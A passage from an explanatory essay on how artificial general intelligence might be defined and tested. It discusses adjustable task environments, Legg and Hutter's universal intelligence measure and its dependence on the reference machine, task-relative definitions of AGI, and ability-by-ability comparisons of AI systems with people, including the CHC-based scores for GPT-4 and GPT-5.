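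*Towards Flexible Task Environments for Comprehensive Evaluation of Artificial Intelligent Systems*, by Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, lists eleven properties of an environment that a tester should be able to adjust. Several resemble the textbook's. The new ones include whether the system can undo its mistakes and get a second chance, and how much control it has, given that its actions may be imprecise or take effect late. The paper also calls for environments with regular cycles, such as day and night, which a good learner would discover. It requires every environment to be repeatable, even one with random events, so that testers can check what happened.

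One proposal is a small programming language for describing environments. In one example, an agent starts at position (4, 10) on a grid and has to reach a goal at (3, 3). At each step it can move by at most one square along each axis, so the quickest route takes seven moves. It gets 10 points for arriving and loses a point for each step that ends elsewhere.

The tester then changes the description. Replacing the goal's fixed position with 4 + 3 sin(t) makes the goal drift back and forth between 1 and 7 as time t passes. Reporting the agent's position one step late, and the goal's position only at every other step, hides some information from the agent. Adding a random-number generator makes the results of moves unpredictable. Replacing the grid moves with a choice of angle makes the space continuous, though this takes more rewriting. Because the rest of the task stays the same, a drop in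 performance after one of these changes is probably due to that change.

Thórisson and colleagues presented this as a preliminary design. Their example also shows a weakness in the 16-cell test. One could make versions of this small task for all 16 cells by moving the goal far enough away. A short program that headed for the goal's last reported position might do quite well in every version without being generally intelligent.

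### Properties do not determine difficulty

The example illustrates a more general objection, that these properties are a poor guide to how hard an environment is. A coin toss is unpredictable, but guessing heads every time is as good a strategy as any. Chess involves no hidden information or chance, yet people spend their lives getting better at it. Noughts and crosses matches Go on all four properties, but it has fewer than 20,000 possible board arrangements, while Russell puts the number of positions in Go at 10¹⁷⁰.

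Part of the reason is that none of the properties measures how much computation an environment requires. Russell told Pinker that if computation were unlimited, an ideal agent could write down the POMDP of the whole universe, solve it, take the first action, and solve it again about every millisecond. He thinks that human intelligence consists largely in making good decisions quickly without being able to do this. Chess, for example, is hard because real players can't find the best move by following every line of play to its end, as a player with unlimited computation could.

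A defender of the proposal can reply that the properties are meant to ensure variety, and that the tester should measure difficulty separately. Thórisson and colleagues suggest scaling up an environment by enlarging its board, increasing its distances or adding dimensions. A tester could then plot success against size within each cell, as Burnell, Burden and colleagues plotted success against the distance to a reward. The plot could be used to check whether the system still performs as well as people as the environment grows.

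Russell's definition also helps exclude the trivial cases, because it covers only environments where people can perform well. A tester could apply it by keeping only environments where skilled people reliably do better than beginners. This would exclude the coin toss, where nobody has any skill, and noughts and crosses, where almost every adult can force a draw. It would also exclude the smallest versions of the grid task.

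These replies keep the proposal workable but complicate it. The tester can't judge an environment's difficulty from its description, since Thórisson and colleagues warn that a small change in the code may have a large effect. People therefore have to try each environment first, and what they find hard may differ from what is hard for a machine, as Kazemi and colleagues found when they lengthened logical expressions.

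### What the system can perceive

Observability also varies with the system. Thórisson and colleagues note that it depends on the range, precision and refresh rate of the available sensors. Fog hides much less of the road from a car with radar than from a human taxi driver. Memory also affects observability. If a game is shown one move at a time, a system that keeps a full record knows the whole position, while one that loses the early moves has to guess part of it. The same environment could therefore belong in different cells for different systems.

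In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues accept this point, writing that observability and difficulty emerge from the interaction between an environment and a system. They also distinguish a system's body, which includes its sensors, from its controller, which does the thinking. This distinction suggests that the tester can reply by giving every controller the same body, so that people and machines have the same information and controls, and then classifying the environment for that body.

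A person and a program given the same information can't always make equal use of it. A program can take in a table of 10,000 numbers at once, and a person can't. Testers could instead let each use its own equipment, as Burnell and colleagues would when they test a system together with its tools. The better rule depends on what the test is meant to measure. A car should be allowed its radar in a test of whether it can drive in fog, but not in a test of whether it can reason about things it can't perceive, because the radar would let it perceive them.

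A related dispute is whether the test needs real bodies. "Any task environment" seems to include kitchens and building sites. A report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) has a chapter on embodied AI, the study of agents that act in the physical world. The chapter's chair, Alan Mackworth, argues that an agent that only watches text or video cannot learn how to act for itself, and that text leaves out much of the common sense that people take for granted.

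The report's panel also surveyed the field and received 475 responses, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). About 31% of the respondents answered the questions on embodied AI. Of these, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, but only 20% thought that such research needs robots, while 52% considered robots useful. The figures probably overstate the field's enthusiasm because people chose whether to answer. Even so, most of those who answered did not rule out simulation, which would make it easier to test a system in thousands of environments. But passing only in simulation would not show that a system could do a physical task such as cooking dinner for a hundred guests.

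### What the tester still has to choose

Once the properties are settled, someone still has to choose the environments within each cell. In an earlier roadmap to human-level AI, Adams, Arel and colleagues addressed the problem of finding suitable environments by proposing seven scenarios as milestones. Seven is too few to support a claim about "any" environment. If a system passes all of 60 randomly chosen environments, one can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about 5% of environments of that kind. Testing 60 in each of 16 cells would require 960 environments. Half of those would have long horizons, and if each of these took a month, a single human attempt at all 480 would take 40 years of work.

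Random choice can also miss weaknesses that a determined opponent would find. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* gives an example from Go, the easiest of the five activities when judged by the four properties. Some Go programs had ratings more than 1,000 points above the best human's, which on the usual scale means winning over 99% of games. Russell's group showed that an average human player could beat such programs with an unusual but legal style of play that would not trouble a human opponent.

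The rules and the board were the same, but the opponent is part of the environment, and this kind of opponent was apparently too unlike those the programs had faced in training. The programs would easily have passed a test that sampled only normal games. So a good test should include people whose job is to look for environments where the system fails. It should also exclude the behaviour of other players less readily than the textbook does.

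Testers must also decide how much time to allow for learning. Hours are a poor measure, because a program may be able to play thousands of games in the time a person takes to play one. Counting attempts is fairer, although a long task may allow only one attempt. Bieger and colleagues argue that testers should measure performance throughout learning instead of only once. They write P(X, A, K) for the performance of system A on task X when it has knowledge K. As the system practises, K grows, and the tester plots P against practice time or finds how long the system takes to reach a given level, such as 90% of maximum performance.

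One system might score 80% on its first day in a new environment and never improve, while another starts at 20% and reaches 95% after a week. A test on the first day would favour the first system, although the second comes closer to what Russell means by learning. Bieger and colleagues would also measure how well a system retains what it has learned, whether new learning interferes with old, and how much experience with one task speeds up learning another, as driving one kind of vehicle helps people learn to drive others.

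They would probably not endorse the 16-cell test as definitive. They call it futile to look for a single test, or even a standard battery, because people want adaptive systems for so many purposes. They would prefer a theory of tasks that helps each tester design a suitable test. That makes sense for an engineer who wants to improve a system or a customer who wants to use one, but it doesn't help people who need a common answer to whether AGI has arrived, which is hard to reach without some standard battery.

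The tester must also set the human standard. If the standard is the median adult's performance in each of the 16 cells, most people would fail. Only one person in 65,536 would reach the median in every cell if abilities in different cells were unrelated. The true share would be larger, because people who do well at one thing tend to do well at others, but it would still be a minority. This standard seems odd if the aim is to match a typical person. It is less odd under Russell's definition, which allows groups, because a group can have its best poker player play poker and its best chemist do the chemistry.

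Russell rejects a single scale of intelligence, since a search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and a chess program is the reverse. He therefore expects no single moment at which AI overtakes people. The 16-cell test would still produce a date. Because it requires a pass in every cell, that date would be the day a system first reached the human standard in its weakest cell. If Russell is right, the system would by then already be far ahead of people in many of the others.

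## Averaging performance over all possible environments

Any test that samples environments depends on who picks them. One way to avoid choosing is to include every environment. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average performance over all environments a computer could simulate, with simpler ones counting for more.

Legg and Hutter started from informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

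### The formula

As in a POMDP, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two coin tosses will produce and earns a reward if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

An agent's universal intelligence is:

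Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
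- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The programs run on an idealised computer called the reference machine.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

E is infinite, so giving every environment the same positive weight would make the total weight infinite. Legg and Hutter therefore halve an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an IQ test should answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 next, which would be marked wrong. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which count more towards its score.

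An environment's weight depends on the length of its description, which is different from its difficulty. An environment with a long description is still easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only two environments, a switch that takes 3 bits to describe and a maze that takes 10. (Real ones would take many more.) The switch has a weight of 2⁻³, or 0.125, and the maze 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. Agent A does slightly better than agent B with the switch but fails completely in the maze, which agent B solves perfectly.

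| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with the switch | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Reward in the maze | 0 | 1.0 |
| Score if the switch takes 3 bits and the maze 10 | 0.1125 | about 0.101 |
| Score if the switch takes 10 bits and the maze 3 | about 0.001 | about 0.126 |

With the original lengths, A scores higher. B's perfect performance in the maze adds less than 0.001 to its score, while A's small advantage with the switch adds 0.0125. The last row gives the scores for a reference machine that has a built-in instruction for drawing mazes but needs a longer program for a switch. The agents behave exactly as before, but B now scores much higher than A.

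The weighting also explains why IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score. Deep Blue plays chess extremely well but can do nothing else, and chess gets little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue would score lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation, because that program can learn something in a great many simple environments. This ranking seems right for a measure of generality.

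They were less sure how people would score. Much of the human brain processes information from human senses, which doesn't help in most computable environments, and they thought people might not do much better than some learning algorithms. So even someone who could calculate Υ exactly would have to measure how people score before using it to say whether a machine had reached human level.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. It considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen, gives each the weight 2^(−K), and picks the action with the highest expected reward. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start with no knowledge of roads. A system built for driving would do better on Earth but worse in almost all other environments.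 The agent that scores highest on this measure may therefore not be the one people would find most useful.

Ng (2025) objects in *On the Definition of Intelligence* that the definition is hard to apply to tasks with no clear environment, goal or reward, such as generating a picture. Adding a reward can force such tasks into the formula, but then somebody has to decide what makes a picture good.

### Choosing the reference machine

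Legg and Hutter knew that complexity depends on the reference machine, but thought that this mattered little. Any such machine can imitate any other with a translation program, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of that program, to the shortest description of anything. A 100-bit translator makes almost no difference to the complexity of something whose shortest description is a trillion bits long.

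But it changes the weights greatly, because each bit doubles or halves a weight. A difference of 7 bits was enough to reverse the result in the worked example, and 100 bits could multiply or divide a weight by about 10³⁰.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can give any agent, even AIXI, a score near zero. For any given agent, there is an environment that never gives a reward if the agent starts with its usual first action, and always gives the full reward if it starts with any other. One can construct a reference machine on which this environment has such a short description that it gets 99.9% of the weight. On that machine, the given agent scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

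For any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is also a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective", although Hutter helped to invent it.

Ruling out machines designed around a trap may not be easy, because a rigged machine need not look very different from one that isn't rigged. Adding about ten bits to the description of every ordinary environment is enough to cut its weight to a thousandth. Leike and Hutter describe an unsuccessful attempt to find a natural choice of machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate each other, and found that the process never settles on a ranking. One could instead require that short programs can translate between the machine and some accepted standard, but as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*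 (2016) observes, one would then have to choose the standard.

Universal intelligence thus has the same weakness as the average score on a list such as BIG-bench, because somebody has to choose the weights. Legg and Hutter do it by choosing a programming language, which is no more neutral than choosing tasks. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them by simplicity.

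### From a definition to a test

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, on any reference machine. To find an environment's complexity, one would have to find a program that describes it and rule out every shorter program that might also do so. Some of those programs run for a very long time, and Turing proved that no method can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. In general, then, one can't be sure that a description is the shortest.

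Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, which a test only has to approximate. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every kind, so in practice they check for many particular regularities. If they instead defined a random sequence as one that passes those checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. This is a good reason to keep the definition and the test separate, but it doesn't establish how well the tests approximate the definition.

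In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" intelligence test for people, animals and machines. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) mention that the test was even intended for extraterrestrial life. Its measure of complexity counts a program's running time as well as its length, which makes the measure computable. The test starts with very simple environments and moves to more complex ones as the agent succeeds. The tester can stop at any time and get an estimate of the agent's intelligence, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

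Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues later tried a simplified version on people and on Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns by trial and error. The two did about equally well. Q-learning can't do most of what people can, so this version probably missed most of what makes people intelligent.

Legg and Veness took a more direct approach with their algorithmic intelligence quotient, or AIQ. They generate programs at random, one bit at a time, and use each one as an environment. A particular 3-bit program comes up one time in eight and a particular 10-bit program one time in 1,024, so short programs get more weight and nobody has to calculate K. The agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sample.

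In "An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure" (2011), Shane Legg and Joel Veness wrote the environments as programs in BF, a tiny language with eight instructions, and added a ninth that produces a random symbol. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action, since they couldn't tell whether it would ever finish. They also ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

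They then tested several learning programs, which ranked roughly as expected, with simple learners beating random play and a scaled-down version of AIXI doing best. (*The anYnt Project Intelligence Test* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) also mentions a working approximation of AIXI.) This is some evidence that AIQ measures how well programs learn simple patterns, but weak evidence about general intelligence, because a few random BF instructions rarely produce an environment anything like a kitchen or a court case.

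Legg and Veness recognised that the choice of language matters. A language built around lists, for example, would favour agents that are good with lists. They thought that an agent as powerful as AIXI would do well with any language if it could first practise on sample environments, but that the choice would affect more limited agents, including every agent anyone can build.

They also considered a more complex reference machine that resembled the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and some physics. Its environments would come up about as often as similar problems do in life. Such a machine would be much harder to build, and the tester would have to decide what life is like, which is the kind of choice universal intelligence was supposed to avoid.

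### Generality relative to a set of tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that nobody can avoid this choice. He writes AGI(A | 𝒯, μ, Π, B) for the claim that agent A is generally intelligent relative to a family of tasks 𝒯, a probability distribution μ over those tasks, a measure of performance Π and a budget B of computing time, memory and other resources. (Legg and Hutter use μ for a single environment.) On his view, someone who says "A is AGI" without specifying 𝒯, μ, Π and B has not made a definite claim.

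The agent has to satisfy nine axioms. Five form the core of the definition:

- **Breadth:** it reaches a stated score on nearly all tasks drawn from μ.
- **Adaptivity:** it becomes competent at a new task after limited practice.
- **Transfer:** experience with some tasks improves its performance on others.
- **Compositionality:** if it can do two tasks separately, it can usually do them in combination without an explosion in cost.
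- **Robustness:** small changes to a task, such as rewording it, seldom make it do much worse.

Majumdar adds four more requirements because people often count them as part of AGI. The agent must pursue goals without being reprogrammed for each one, benefit from tools, judge accurately how likely it is to succeed, and rarely break constraints such as safety rules.

To argue for relativity, he considers an agent that does well at one task and badly at another. The agent can meet the standard if μ consists entirely of the first task, but fails if μ consists entirely of the second. Hardly anyone would call a single-task distribution general, but the result also depends on μ in more realistic mixtures. Suppose a system succeeds at 99% of office tasks and 60% of household repairs, and breadth requires success at 90% of all tasks. The system passes if 90% of the tasks are office work (95% overall)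 but fails if half are (about 80%).

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change to the distribution can stop a system from being AGI. His proof doesn't support this, because it requires a change larger than the failure rate that the breadth axiom allows. A small change can disqualify only a system that barely passes. Suppose the axiom allows failure on 5% of tasks and the system fails on 1%. Replacing 3% of the tasks with ones it always fails would raise its failure rate to only about 4%, so it would still satisfy the axiom.

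His argument shows that anyone forecasting a date for AGI has to specify the tasks, their weights and the standard. Once they have, his own definition gives the forecast a clear meaning, so his conclusion that predicting a date is a category error is too strong.

### Does undecidability rule out testing?

Majumdar claims that no computable procedure can reliably certify AGI. He bases this on Rice's theorem, which applies to any property of a program's behavior, rather than of its code, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no procedure can correctly determine from the code of every possible program whether the program has it. Satisfying the nine axioms is such a property, so no procedure can correctly sort all possible programs into AGI and not AGI.

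Rice's theorem, which concerns programs that may run forever, might not apply even on Majumdar's own terms, since his agents have to stay within a budget of computing time. If the list of tasks is finite, one could in principle run an agent on each task until it finishes or uses up its budget, then check the results against the axioms.

But even if it applied, it wouldn't prevent anyone from testing a particular system, because the tester doesn't need a method that works for every possible program. For example, anyone can run a particular program and watch it stop, even though no procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop.

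The theorem also concerns only procedures that never make a mistake, and statistical tests sometimes do. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 tasks at random from the stated distribution and the system succeeds at 930 of them. Its true success rate is then probably between about 91% and 95%, a range calculated by a method that is right 19 times out of 20. That is good evidence that the system meets a 90% standard for breadth, whatever its code looks like. The tester would have to check the other axioms separately, but could use similar methods for most of them.

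Majumdar's paper contains a result that expresses the worry about contamination mathematically. Suppose a developer adapts an agent using n sample tasks and then reports its average score on those same tasks. The expected difference between that score and the agent's average over the whole distribution is at most √(2I/n), where scores run from 0 to 1 and I measures how much information about the sample the agent has absorbed. If it has absorbed none, the expected difference is zero. With 1,000 tasks and an I of 5 (about 7 bits), the reported score could differ from the true average by up to 10 percentage points on average.

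If a standard allows a 5% failure rate, a tester would need millions of tasks to distinguish a system that fails 4.99% of the time from one that fails 5.01%. A sample also can't measure performance on tasks outside the distribution it was drawn from. These limits are familiar in medicine and manufacturing and are unrelated to undecidability. People in those fields deal with them by requiring a margin of safety and checking that the sample resembles the cases they care about.

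### Is anything generally intelligent?

Some researchers go further than Majumdar and deny that general intelligence exists. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), co-written by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argues that people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Evolution made people good at what their survival required, such as walking and recognising objects. They find chess hard, though playing it well takes relatively little computation. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but an ordinary computer can easily beat him, so in the paper's view he is good at chess only by human standards.

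Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already responded to this argument in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis said the argument was based on confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

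They are right about the fraction, but it matters only if "general" means covering all possible problems. Their main theoretical support is the "no free lunch" theorem that all learning algorithms do equally well on average when every possible problem has equal weight. But most of those problems have no pattern to learn, and nobody needs to solve them. The theorem doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's average, which gives simple environments more weight, or to a test based on human tasks, which leaves most problems out.

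Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists are more useful than generalists. They say that, with limited resources, a system that both predicts protein structures and does laundry will probably be worse at proteins than a system that only works on proteins. Alison Gopnik similarly argues that some abilities work against each other. This is a reason to doubt that one system will be best at everything, but a system can be more general than a specialist without matching it in its specialty, just as a family doctor has a wider range than a cardiologist but knows less about hearts.

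They propose instead "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills, which is close to François Chollet's definition of intelligence. Although they reject the word "general", their goal is broader and more demanding than most definitions of AGI. They don't explain how to decide which tasks are useful, and a tester would still face the problem that a system may learn some things quickly and others slowly.

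A better response to the sceptics is to treat generality as a matter of degree over a stated range. Ng does this by describing a more general intelligence as one that works across a wider range of concepts. If one system can do everything another can and more, we can call it more general without choosing how to weight the environments.

The range of environments has to be limited, though. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, because for any agent, some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes its rival. A person is therefore not strictly more general than a thermostat across all computable environments, although the person obviously is across the tasks that people actually do.

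## Comparing systems with people, ability by ability

If generality has to be defined relative to a range of tasks, the obvious range is what people can do. Several researchers have therefore divided human ability into parts and compared AI systems with people on each. They disagree mostly about how to grade a system that does very well on some parts and very badly on others.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues sort systems by performance, for which they have six levels, and by breadth. The examples below are theirs, from September 2023.

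| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | A calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
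| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

A system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple programming, but its overall rating was Emerging because it was at that level on most other tasks, such as mathematics.

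Morris and colleagues' first principle is to judge a system by what it can do, not by how it does it. The system doesn't have to think or learn as people do, and it doesn't need a body, although being able to do physical tasks would make it more general. It must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help, because its makers can't prepare it for every possible use.

The scheme has only two categories of breadth, "narrow" and "general", even though Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, which can vary by degree. Suppose two systems do at least as well as an unskilled person on every task. One matches the median skilled adult on 5% of tasks and the other on 45%. Both are Emerging AGI, though the second is much closer to the next level.

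"Levels of AGI" suggests that the share of tasks a system must pass will probably be very high but below 100%, since people aren't good at everything either. But it also says that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. Taken literally, that would require a system to pass 100% of such tasks. The paper tries to reconcile the two claims by arguing that a system's remaining failures may eventually be too unusual to matter in practice, but somebody has to decide which failures are that unusual.

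### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence.

The theory comes from a century of giving people many different tests and using factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one test of spatial scanning also do well on others, psychologists treat those tests as measuring a single narrow ability. They group narrow abilities whose scores also rise and fall together into about ten broad ones, such as visual processing. People who are strong in one broad ability also tend to be strong in the others, so the theory puts a general factor, called *g*, at the top. Almost all major IQ tests now follow this theory to some extent.

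Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each, and call a system AGI if it scores 100.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
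| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

(An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58.)

Each narrow ability within a domain has its own share of the points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction (working out a rule from examples), 2 each for deduction and for understanding what other people know, and 1 each for planning and adaptation. One test of adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person must figure out how to sort a deck of cards when told only "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 got no points for adaptation, half the points for induction, and full marks for the rest.

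GPT-4 got two of its four zeros because it could neither see nor hear. GPT-5's only zero is for storing new information in long-term memory. A tester might check this ability by showing it a draft of a novel and asking it the next day to summarise the ending. Both models also got no points for avoiding hallucinations, which are made-up answers that a system presents as fact. One test question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, though he never fought there. Both models read, write and calculate quickly, but they got only 3 points for speed because GPT-4 could not do the tests that involve images, sounds or moving a pointer, and GPT-5 was slow at them.

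Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. The definition should therefore become outdated more slowly than a benchmark like BIG-bench, but two honest graders could give the same system different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

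A score of 100 also doesn't describe a typical graduate, since it requires mastery of every domain. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and an integral from calculus, and most well-educated adults would presumably miss at least one. Burnell and colleagues criticize existing schemes, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Until somebody grades a large group of people the same way, it is hard to know how many would reach 100, or how a score of 57 compares with theirs.

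In August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer systems have overtaken GPT-5 on most benchmarks, so these scores can't show whether any system of 2026 is AGI.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, nevertheless read the scores as a measure of distance to AGI. They argue that AI is already halfway there and that the rest will mostly take ordinary research and engineering. They may be right, but a score of 57 doesn't show it, because some points may be much harder to gain than others. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the mathematics score rose from 4 to 10, while the memory storage score stayed at 0.

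### Profiles instead of a score

Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also divide intelligence into ten parts, but they do not add the scores into a total. Their ten faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning and self-restraint, problem solving, and social cognition. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they would still measure it for every faculty. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the points and spread social skills across several domains.

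The DeepMind protocol has three stages. First, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private and independently checked, isolate one faculty at a time, and range from easy to hard for people. They should also come in several formats, such as multiple choice and open answers, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score.

Second, the testers give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, representative sample of adults. Third, they calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile. They should also report how uncertain each result is, since a system can give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

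Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the human median on any of the ten faculties to struggle with at least some real situations. A system that beats the median on all ten would probably do well in many situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks before drawing conclusions, because no sample covers everything people can do.

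As with the 16-cell test, most people would fall below the median on at least one of the ten faculties. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, about one person in 11 would beat the median on all ten. A system that passed would have fewer weak points than most people in the comparison group.

In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo prefers percentiles to a comparison with the average person, but points out that they make a test's influence depend on how much people differ. Suppose almost everyone recognises between 97% and 99% of household objects in photographs. A system that recognises 96% would be near the bottom of the human range, even though it is almost as good as anyone. On a task where people vary widely, a much bigger shortfall might barely change its percentile. Hernández-Orallo would prefer a scale that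 doesn't depend on who takes the test.

The DeepMind paper illustrates the method with three imaginary systems because good tests don't yet exist for much of the list. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues announced a public competition on Kaggle, with $200,000 in prizes, to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed on April 16, and the results were due on June 1. Entrants could try their tests on leading models, but even a winning test would be only a candidate for the first stage. Somebody would still have to give it to a representative sample of people before it could contribute to a profile.

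### Average or minimum

A system that scored 100% in nine of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains and 0% in the tenth, long-term memory storage, would have an average of 90% but a minimum of 0%. Morris and colleagues require a certain standard on "most" tasks. Under a similar rule for domains, the system would pass if "most" meant 90% of them and fail if it meant 95%.

Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example to warn against relying on their own total score. They say such a system would have a kind of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest part, and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

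Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the average. The proposal uses a family of averages that differ in how severely they punish a low score:

M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Each s is the score in one of n domains. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the minimum score as p goes to minus infinity. For a system that scores 90% in one domain and 10% in another, the ordinary average is 50%, the geometric mean is 30%, the harmonic mean is 18% and the minimum is 10%.

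Fourati averages M over all values of p from −1 to 1 instead of picking one. GPT-4 then scores 7% instead of 27%, and GPT-5 scores 24% instead of 58%. Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because the average and the puzzle scores measure different things. If the puzzles had been easier, GPT-5 would have scored higher on them without being any more general.

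Fourati's score is also very sensitive to zeros. A single zero makes both the geometric and the harmonic mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. Using 1% instead would raise GPT-5's score from 24% to about 36%. Raising GPT-5's memory storage alone from 0% to 30% would add only 3 points to its ordinary average, but would raise its score on Fourati's measure from 24% to about 55%. Most of the difference between 58% and 24% therefore comes from this one domain.

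Taking the minimum avoids having to weight the domains, but it makes the result depend on how one divides them. In the version of CHC that Hernández-Orallo describes, storing and retrieving long-term memories is a single ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had also treated it as one domain and averaged the storage and retrieval scores, GPT-5's minimum would have been 20%, for long-term memory, instead of 0%. Its average over the resulting nine domains would have been 61%. Dividing the domains more finely has the opposite effect. GPT-5 scores 70% for on-the-spot reasoning as a whole, but 0% for the adaptation part. When Fourati combines the five parts with a weighted geometric mean, the reasoning score falls to 19%.

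The choice between average and minimum matters less near the top of the scale. Hendrycks and colleagues require 100% for AGI, and an average can reach 100% only if every domain does. A slightly lower pass mark also rules out serious gaps. If the average over ten domains is 95%, none can be below 50%, because a lower score would by itself lower the average by more than 5 points. The average is therefore a reasonable test of whether a system has reached AGI, provided that the pass mark is high enough, but a poor guide to how general a system that scores 57% is. In a note attached to his essay with Hiscott, Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gives even odds that a system will reach 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance that one will by the end of 2030.

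### Whether human tests work on machines

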